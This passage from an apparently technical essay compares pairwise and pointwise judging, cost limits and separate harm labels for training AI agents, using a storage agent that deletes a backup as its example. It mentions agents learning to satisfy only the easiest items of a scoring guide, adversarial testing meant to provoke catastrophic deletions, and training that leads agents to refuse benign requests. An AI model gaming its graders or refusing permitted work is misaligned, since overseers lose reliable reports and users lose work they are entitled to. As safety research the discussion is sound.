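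This failure resembles the storage problem, since good work leads the judge to overlook or excuse one harmful action. It occurred even though a single violation decides the label under the benchmark's rule. The storage case may be harder because the user never asks for anything suspicious and nothing prompts the judge to look for harm.

Judges made related mistakes in other categories. They often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, and gave credit for retrying a failed call even when nothing had changed. A judge with this habit might prefer a storage run that deletes more folders because it seems to have done more work.

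### Why ranking can improve ordinary task performance

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to prefer comparisons, but it concerns the quality of the agent's work more than harm. The paper points out that an agent's attempts become more alike as it improves, so a pointwise judge might score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. In the paper's example, repeated scores for the same trajectory varied about as much as scores for different trajectories. GRPO divides by the scores' small standard deviation, which turns this noise into full-sized advantages.

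If the noise in the scores is as large as the true differences in quality, and both follow a normal distribution, the better of two runs gets the higher score only 75% of the time. A direct comparison may do better because the judge can look for whatever distinguishes the two runs.

ArenaRL runs a knockout tournament among the agent's attempts and rewards each attempt according to its final rank. With eight attempts per task, it needed 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and the trained agent did almost as well (a 32.5% win rate against reference answers, compared with 32.9%). Tournament-GRPO instead runs several knockout tournaments and adds up each attempt's wins. Both methods improved performance on open-ended tasks:

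| Test | Best pointwise method | Tournament ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate against reference answers | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, win rate against reference answers | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Deep Research Bench, overall score | 50.7 | 55.1 |

The first two rows come from ArenaRL and the third from Tournament-GRPO. ArenaRL's comparison favours ranking because the ranking judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judges saw only the final answer. The percentages for research reports also leave out failed attempts. The pointwise agents produced a valid report on only 17% to 21% of tasks, compared with 99% for ArenaRL.

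Yang and colleagues used the same judge for all the training methods, but report only one training run for each. After the first pass through the data, comparing every pair scored 46.3, while the best pointwise method scored 42.8. After the second pass, a pointwise method that scored each item on a checklist reached 50.7, and comparing every pair reached 50.6. The best tournament scored higher than both, but tournament scores varied considerably with the settings. Training was also slower with ranking, taking about 68 hours for one pass with one of the best tournament settings, compared with an average of 11 hours for the pointwise methods.

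The deleted backup is hard to detect because a judge can overlook it, not because similar scores are noisy. A pointwise judge who notices the deletion can score that run far below the others, and one who misses it will probably miss it in a comparison too. Ranking also lowers the maximum penalty. In a group of 16, GRPO allows a penalty of up to 3.87 standard deviations with pointwise scores, but the run ranked last always gets a penalty of 1.63.

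A ranking also does not identify the step that caused harm. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, extend ArenaRL by asking the judge which steps helped the winning trajectory succeed. If $A_i$ is the advantage of trajectory $i$, step $k$ receives

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\,g_i^k$$

where $g_i^k$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the judge credited that step. A fully credited step in a winning trajectory gets twice the usual advantage. In a low-ranked trajectory, $A_i$ is negative and the second term is zero, so every step gets the same penalty. If the run that deletes the backup ranks last, opening the archive folder is penalised as much as the deletion. If it ranks first because the deletion freed so much space, the judge may credit the deletion, and training would then reinforce it more strongly than the steps around it.

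### Biases in pairwise and pointwise judging

A pairwise judge may favour whichever run comes first. A pointwise judge avoids this error because it sees only one run, but its standards may vary between tasks. Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent may learn to satisfy the easiest items on a scoring guide, so that those items no longer distinguish good runs from better ones. For example, a high score for a clear report would not help identify the run that kept the backup.

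Wang and colleagues cite some earlier work that found comparisons match human judgements better than ratings do in certain subjective tasks. But they also cite *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, a 2025 paper by Tripathi and colleagues, as evidence that presentation and irrelevant details can sway comparisons. In the storage example, the amount of space freed could sway a comparison, because placing two reports side by side makes the larger number stand out.

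Pairwise judges can also have position bias. In one MOSAIC training run, the judge preferred the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order so that no trajectory benefits on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. Suppose the judge picks the first trajectory regardless of its content in 20% of comparisons and always notices the deletion in the rest. With random order, the destructive trajectory wins 10% of its comparisons. In a group with three clean trajectories, it has a 27% chance of winning at least one.

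ArenaRL and Plan-RewardBench counter this bias by having each judge compare every pair in both orders. This doubles the number of judgements, and it cannot correct a judge that misses the deletion and prefers the destructive run in both orders.

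## Labelling harm separately from preference

A designer can ask the judge separately how good a run was and whether it did serious harm, instead of asking for one verdict that mixes the two. The second answer is a pointwise label for harm.

### When a single disaster counts as failure

In the strictest version of this approach, a catastrophe is an event that the designer will not accept even once. The agent carries out a series of tasks and earns a reward between 0 and 1 on each. A judge can tell from the record of any run whether a catastrophe occurred. The agent's performance has two separate measures, the probability that it causes a catastrophe in real use and the reward it earns if it doesn't. Reward for fast archiving therefore doesn't offset the loss of a backup.

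The judge has no time to check actions while the agent is working, but she can label invented records as well as real ones. Training can therefore begin before the agent touches a real system. An opponent, which may be a person or another model, invents storage systems and tries to make the agent delete a backup. Each deletion goes into the training data with a reward of −1, and the agent starts real work only after the opponent has failed a set number of times in a row. If the opponent could search every possible storage system, a competent learner would eventually stop making catastrophic mistakes. There are far too many systems to search, so in practice the agent's safety depends on the opponent finding the failures that real use would expose.

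Staged tests can also shorten the final check. The earlier example needed about 3,000 ordinary runs to rule out a deletion rate of 1 in 1,000. If the staged tests make every dangerous situation at least 100 times as common as in ordinary work, about 30 staged runs are enough. But the engineers have to know which situations are dangerous, and the calculation fails for any they leave out.

The model also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever happens around it. This is false if the judge looks only at outcomes, because a fire could destroy the backup however careful the agent was. The judge therefore has to decide whether the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it should have been able to handle, which is harder than checking whether the backup still exists. A very capable agent might also take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. The judge would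 then need to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

Special training may still be needed for an agent that understands its users and accepts their correction. Such an agent would plausibly know not to destroy their data if it recognised the harm, but the storage agent deletes the backup because it mistakes it for a duplicate.

### Setting a limit on average cost

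Most practical methods accept a small amount of harm and set a limit on it. If $R$ is a run's reward for useful work and $C$ is its cost, meaning the harm it does, the designer chooses a limit $d$ and trains the policy to solve

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual way to train on this objective, which is to maximise the average of

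$$R - \lambda\,(C - d)$$

The program raises the penalty weight λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

Suppose a lost backup has a harm score of 1, everything else scores 0, and the company sets the limit at 1 in 10,000. The risky policy from the earlier example gains about 0.405 points per run by skipping checks, and it deletes the backup once in 1,000 runs. Training raises the weight λ until the penalty cancels the gain, which happens when 0.001λ = 0.405, or λ = 405. The company only has to decide how often it would tolerate losing a backup, and training works out how many points to subtract for each loss.

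Finding the right value of λ takes many runs. If the program updates λ after every 500 runs, about 61% of the updates will cover runs with no deletion, and each of those will lower λ. On average λ moves in the right direction, but it rises only in occasional jumps.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

With a cost of 0 or 1, the average cost is the same as the probability of harm. When costs differ in size, a limit on the average can permit a rare disaster. Suppose one policy misfiles a folder in half of its runs, at a cost of 1, and another never misfiles anything but deletes the backup in 1 run out of 1,000, at a cost of 500:

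| Measure | Misfiles folders | Deletes the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a cost above 100 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 50 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of runs | 1 | 500 |

Both policies satisfy a limit of 0.5 on the average cost. The second may violate a limit on the chance of a large cost, or a limit on the average cost over the worst runs, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trains language models to improve the average reward over their worst responses instead of over all of them.

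A limit on the probability of harm requires only a label for each run, but CVaR also depends on the size of the costs, which ordinary comparisons do not determine. Estimating either one requires enough runs to include the harm. If the company estimates its tail from 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that none includes a deletion, in which case the two policies' worst runs would have costs of 1 and 0.

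Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a new policy's whole distribution of costs with a reference policy's. Ideally, the new policy would be no more likely than the reference to exceed any level of cost, a condition called stochastic dominance. This would stop a policy from making up for one disaster by causing fewer small harms. They report that chatbot answers were less harmful than under a limit on average cost, and similarly helpful.

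However, the constraint they train with is weaker than dominance. It ranks each policy's runs by cost, compares the two policies at each rank, and adds up the gaps where the new policy's cost is lower, ignoring those where it is higher. If the reference is the policy that misfiles folders, the policy that deletes the backup gets a total of 0.499, so it would pass a requirement of 0.4. The paper acknowledges that a positive total does not guarantee dominance.

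A policy can also exceed its limit after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the standard method gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit, and adds such a guarantee. This takes a lot of data when the harm is rare. For example, showing with 95% confidence that deletions occur in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a deletion.

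The agent may also do irreversible harm during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to stay within the limits, including the slightly altered ones run only to collect feedback.

### Separate comparisons for harm

These limits depend on how well cost is measured. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) learned a measure of cost for chatbots from both labels and comparisons. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels were used to train a cost model.

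The labels fix the zero point that comparisons leave arbitrary. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. Each label then becomes a comparison with that answer. If $C$ is an answer's cost, the chance that a labeller calls it unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

Two answers that are both unsafe therefore both get positive costs, whichever is worse.

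After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. From the second round on, researchers added prompts that provoked harmful answers. People also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). Training on the overall preferences improved harmlessness much less.

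The comparisons helped too, since harmlessness improved far less when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost instead of the full cost model. They also tried seven fixed weights between reward and cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as adjusting the weight during training.

Their limit can still allow rare harm, though. They first required every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset unsafe ones in the average. Suppose the cost model assigns −3 to harmless storage runs and +10 to runs that delete the backup. The agent could then delete the backup in up to 23% of its runs and still meet an average limit of 0.

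The company could lower the limit to −2.9987, which allows one deletion in 10,000 runs. If the cost model then drifted and scored harmless runs at −3.01, the same limit would allow almost nine. Giving every harmless run a cost of exactly 0 would prevent negative costs from offsetting the cost of deletions.

### Labels on trajectories

A chatbot's answer is short, whereas a label on a long run leaves open which step was unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show an evaluator a complete trajectory and then ask about each segment of it. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step, and every step inherits its segment's label. If step $x$ appears $g(x)$ times in safe segments and $b(x)$ times in unsafe ones, the learner estimates the chance that it is safe as

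$$\frac{g(x)}{g(x)+b(x)}$$

and treats the step as unsafe if this is below one half.

Suppose the storage company labels 1,000 complete runs, of which 20 contain the deletion. Opening the archive folder happens in every run, so its estimate is 98% and the learner treats it as safe. Deleting the backup happens only in the unsafe runs, so its estimate is 0%. If the agent lists the backups only just before deleting one, listing also gets 0%. The labels give both steps the full penalty instead of splitting it between them, as the comparisons in the earlier example could, so the agent gains nothing by skipping one. However, listing the backups is harmless, and the learner will mark it as unsafe until at least 20 harmless runs include it.

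With enough accurate labels, these errors only overstate the cost, so a policy whose learned cost is within the limit also has a true cost within it. This no longer holds when labellers miss harm. If they overlook more than half of the deletions, deletions appear more often in runs marked safe than in runs marked unsafe, and the learner treats them as safe.

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and cars, using correct labels generated by a program. Labels on complete runs were enough for some tasks. For example, a running robot broke its speed limit in 0.06% of its steps and earned 76% as much reward as the best run of an agent given the true costs. But the hardest tasks needed a label for every step, because the robot touched small obstacles only briefly. The storage case is similar, since the deletion is one action in 200.

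To reduce the labelling, Chirra and colleagues showed the evaluator only trajectories with enough unfamiliar situations, which worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the model's uncertainty. However, this method might miss the run that deletes the backup, because the agent deletes the backup when it looks like any other duplicate.

### When the learned costs are too low

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that costs fitted with a Bradley-Terry model are a poor basis for a limit on average cost. Such a limit depends on the sizes of the costs, but comparisons mainly determine their order. In many robot tasks the true costs have a long upper tail because one accident leads to others, as when a robot that hits an obstacle is then more likely to be near other hazards. Li and colleagues found that the fitted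 costs were spread more symmetrically, which made the average too low. An agent could therefore stay within the limit on the fitted costs while exceeding it on the true costs.

Their remedy is a "dead zone". The Safe RLHF cost model learns that an unsafe run should cost more than 0, while theirs learns that it should cost more than some δ above 0. The loss for an unsafe run is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-\delta)}}$$

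This is the margin formula from the earlier discussion of severity, applied to a comparison with the safety boundary.

They tested it on simulated robots that have to complete a task while avoiding obstacles. The table gives the true average cost after training:

| Task and limit | True costs known | Safe RLHF cost model | Dead zone | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
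| Push a box (35) | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Press a button (40) | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The Safe RLHF cost model exceeded the cost limit by 20% to 35% in these tasks, although it had safety labels as well as comparisons. In three running and walking tasks, it exceeded the limit by less or not at all. The dead zone kept the average cost within the limit in all six tasks, but it reduced the reward earned in the box-pushing task from 4.09 to 3.20.

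Chirra and colleagues' method was so cautious that its agent earned a negative reward in the button task. This may not be a fair test of the method. Li and colleagues attribute its poor results to labels on segments, and Chirra and colleagues' own experiments used a label for every step. In those experiments, the method earned 94% as much reward in a goal task as the best agent that knew the true costs.

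Li and colleagues tried the simpler fix of lowering the limit with the Safe RLHF cost model. This reduced the true cost, but the balance between cost and reward was worse than with the dead zone. They add that a designer who learns the limit from labels doesn't know the true limit and so can't tell how far to lower it.

The dead zone solves only part of the problem for a lost backup, because it uses the same δ for every unsafe run and so pushes a misfiled contract and a lost backup past the same threshold. The paper proves that the dead zone makes the tail heavier, but not that it makes the tail heavy enough. In the paper's tests, a δ of 1 worked best, and a δ of 2 made the agents too cautious. During training, the method adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. A small batch of storage runs would usually contain no deletions, so it would give no reason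 to raise δ. The method also assumes that people make no labelling errors.

### Asking about safety before preference

In the racing-game study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, real people first judged whether each of two clips was safe. They said which clip they preferred only if both were safe. If just one was safe, it won automatically. This gives serious harm priority over preference, as in the earlier rule for avoiding cycles.

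The reward model then learns from a target probability for each pair. In the main experiments, the target was 100% when safety decided the pair and 75% when the user preferred one of two safe clips. No finite score gap gives a probability of 100%, so training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's score, as with the earlier run that always lost. With 500 answers, cars trained this way spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. They also drove more slowly into turns and earned less reward than cars whose users could call two clips equal.

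The safety questions added little work, since an answer took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for a plain preference. When a second person answered the same questions, the two disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe, excluding pairs that either skipped. However, driving on grass is easy to see, and both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs.

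Labelling mistakes about safety did much more damage than mistakes about preference. Corrupting 60% of the preferences between safe clips barely affected how often the car left the road. Corrupting up to 10% of the answers for pairs with an unsafe clip had a limited effect, but beyond 15% driving performance collapsed.

The method also discards some of the information it collects. If the user labels both clips unsafe, it records a tie, and the reward model learns only that their scores should be close, not that both clips show harm. A storage company could keep these labels and train a separate cost model on them.

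### The price of separate labels

Labellers set the threshold between safe and unsafe differently. In the racing game, the second labeller treated most cases at the edge of the road as safe, and the car trained on her answers drove closer to the edge. When one labeller compares two runs, her strictness applies to both and largely cancels out. A labeller who considers every deletion alarming can still say which of two is worse. Comparisons are therefore less sensitive to differences between labellers, but they don't provide the common zero point needed to set a limit.

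False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. Suppose labellers catch every deleted backup but also flag 1% of harmless runs. If 10 out of 10,000 runs delete a backup, labellers flag those 10 and about 100 harmless ones. They would also flag 1% of runs from an agent that never deletes a backup, so it would seem to exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000. λ would then keep rising until the agent avoided whatever triggers the false alarms, perhaps by no longer deleting anything. A chatbot could similarly learn to refuse innocent questions.

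The company could raise the limit to allow for false alarms, as Chirra and colleagues did to correct for overestimated costs. This improved the reward in the task they tried, but their safety guarantee no longer holds if the limit is raised by more than the overestimate. In the storage example, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 10 from one set of 10,000 runs to the next, which is as large as the total number of real deletions.

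Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If both runs delete harmless folders, a judge has no reason to penalise either for it, and a run that refuses to delete anything will usually lose to one that does the job. For the same reason, comparisons miss harm that both runs share. They can also still cause over-refusal, as the pairwise training in MOSAIC led the agent to refuse more benign requests.

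Someone also has to choose the limit. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows it, while Dai and colleagues leave it as a setting. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons needs no limit, but its fitted scores still determine how much risk the agent accepts for more speed. An explicit limit at least lets the company see and dispute the choice.

Neither comparisons nor separate harm labels reveal a harm that is missing from the record. Comparisons may help when the harm is visible but easy to overlook, because a judge who sees a folder survive in one run and disappear in the other can ask why. They also let the judge act on a harm that nobody listed. If the agent makes private files public and the company's only safety question is about lost data, a labeller will correctly answer that no data was lost, but a judge choosing the better run can still reject the one that exposed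 the files.
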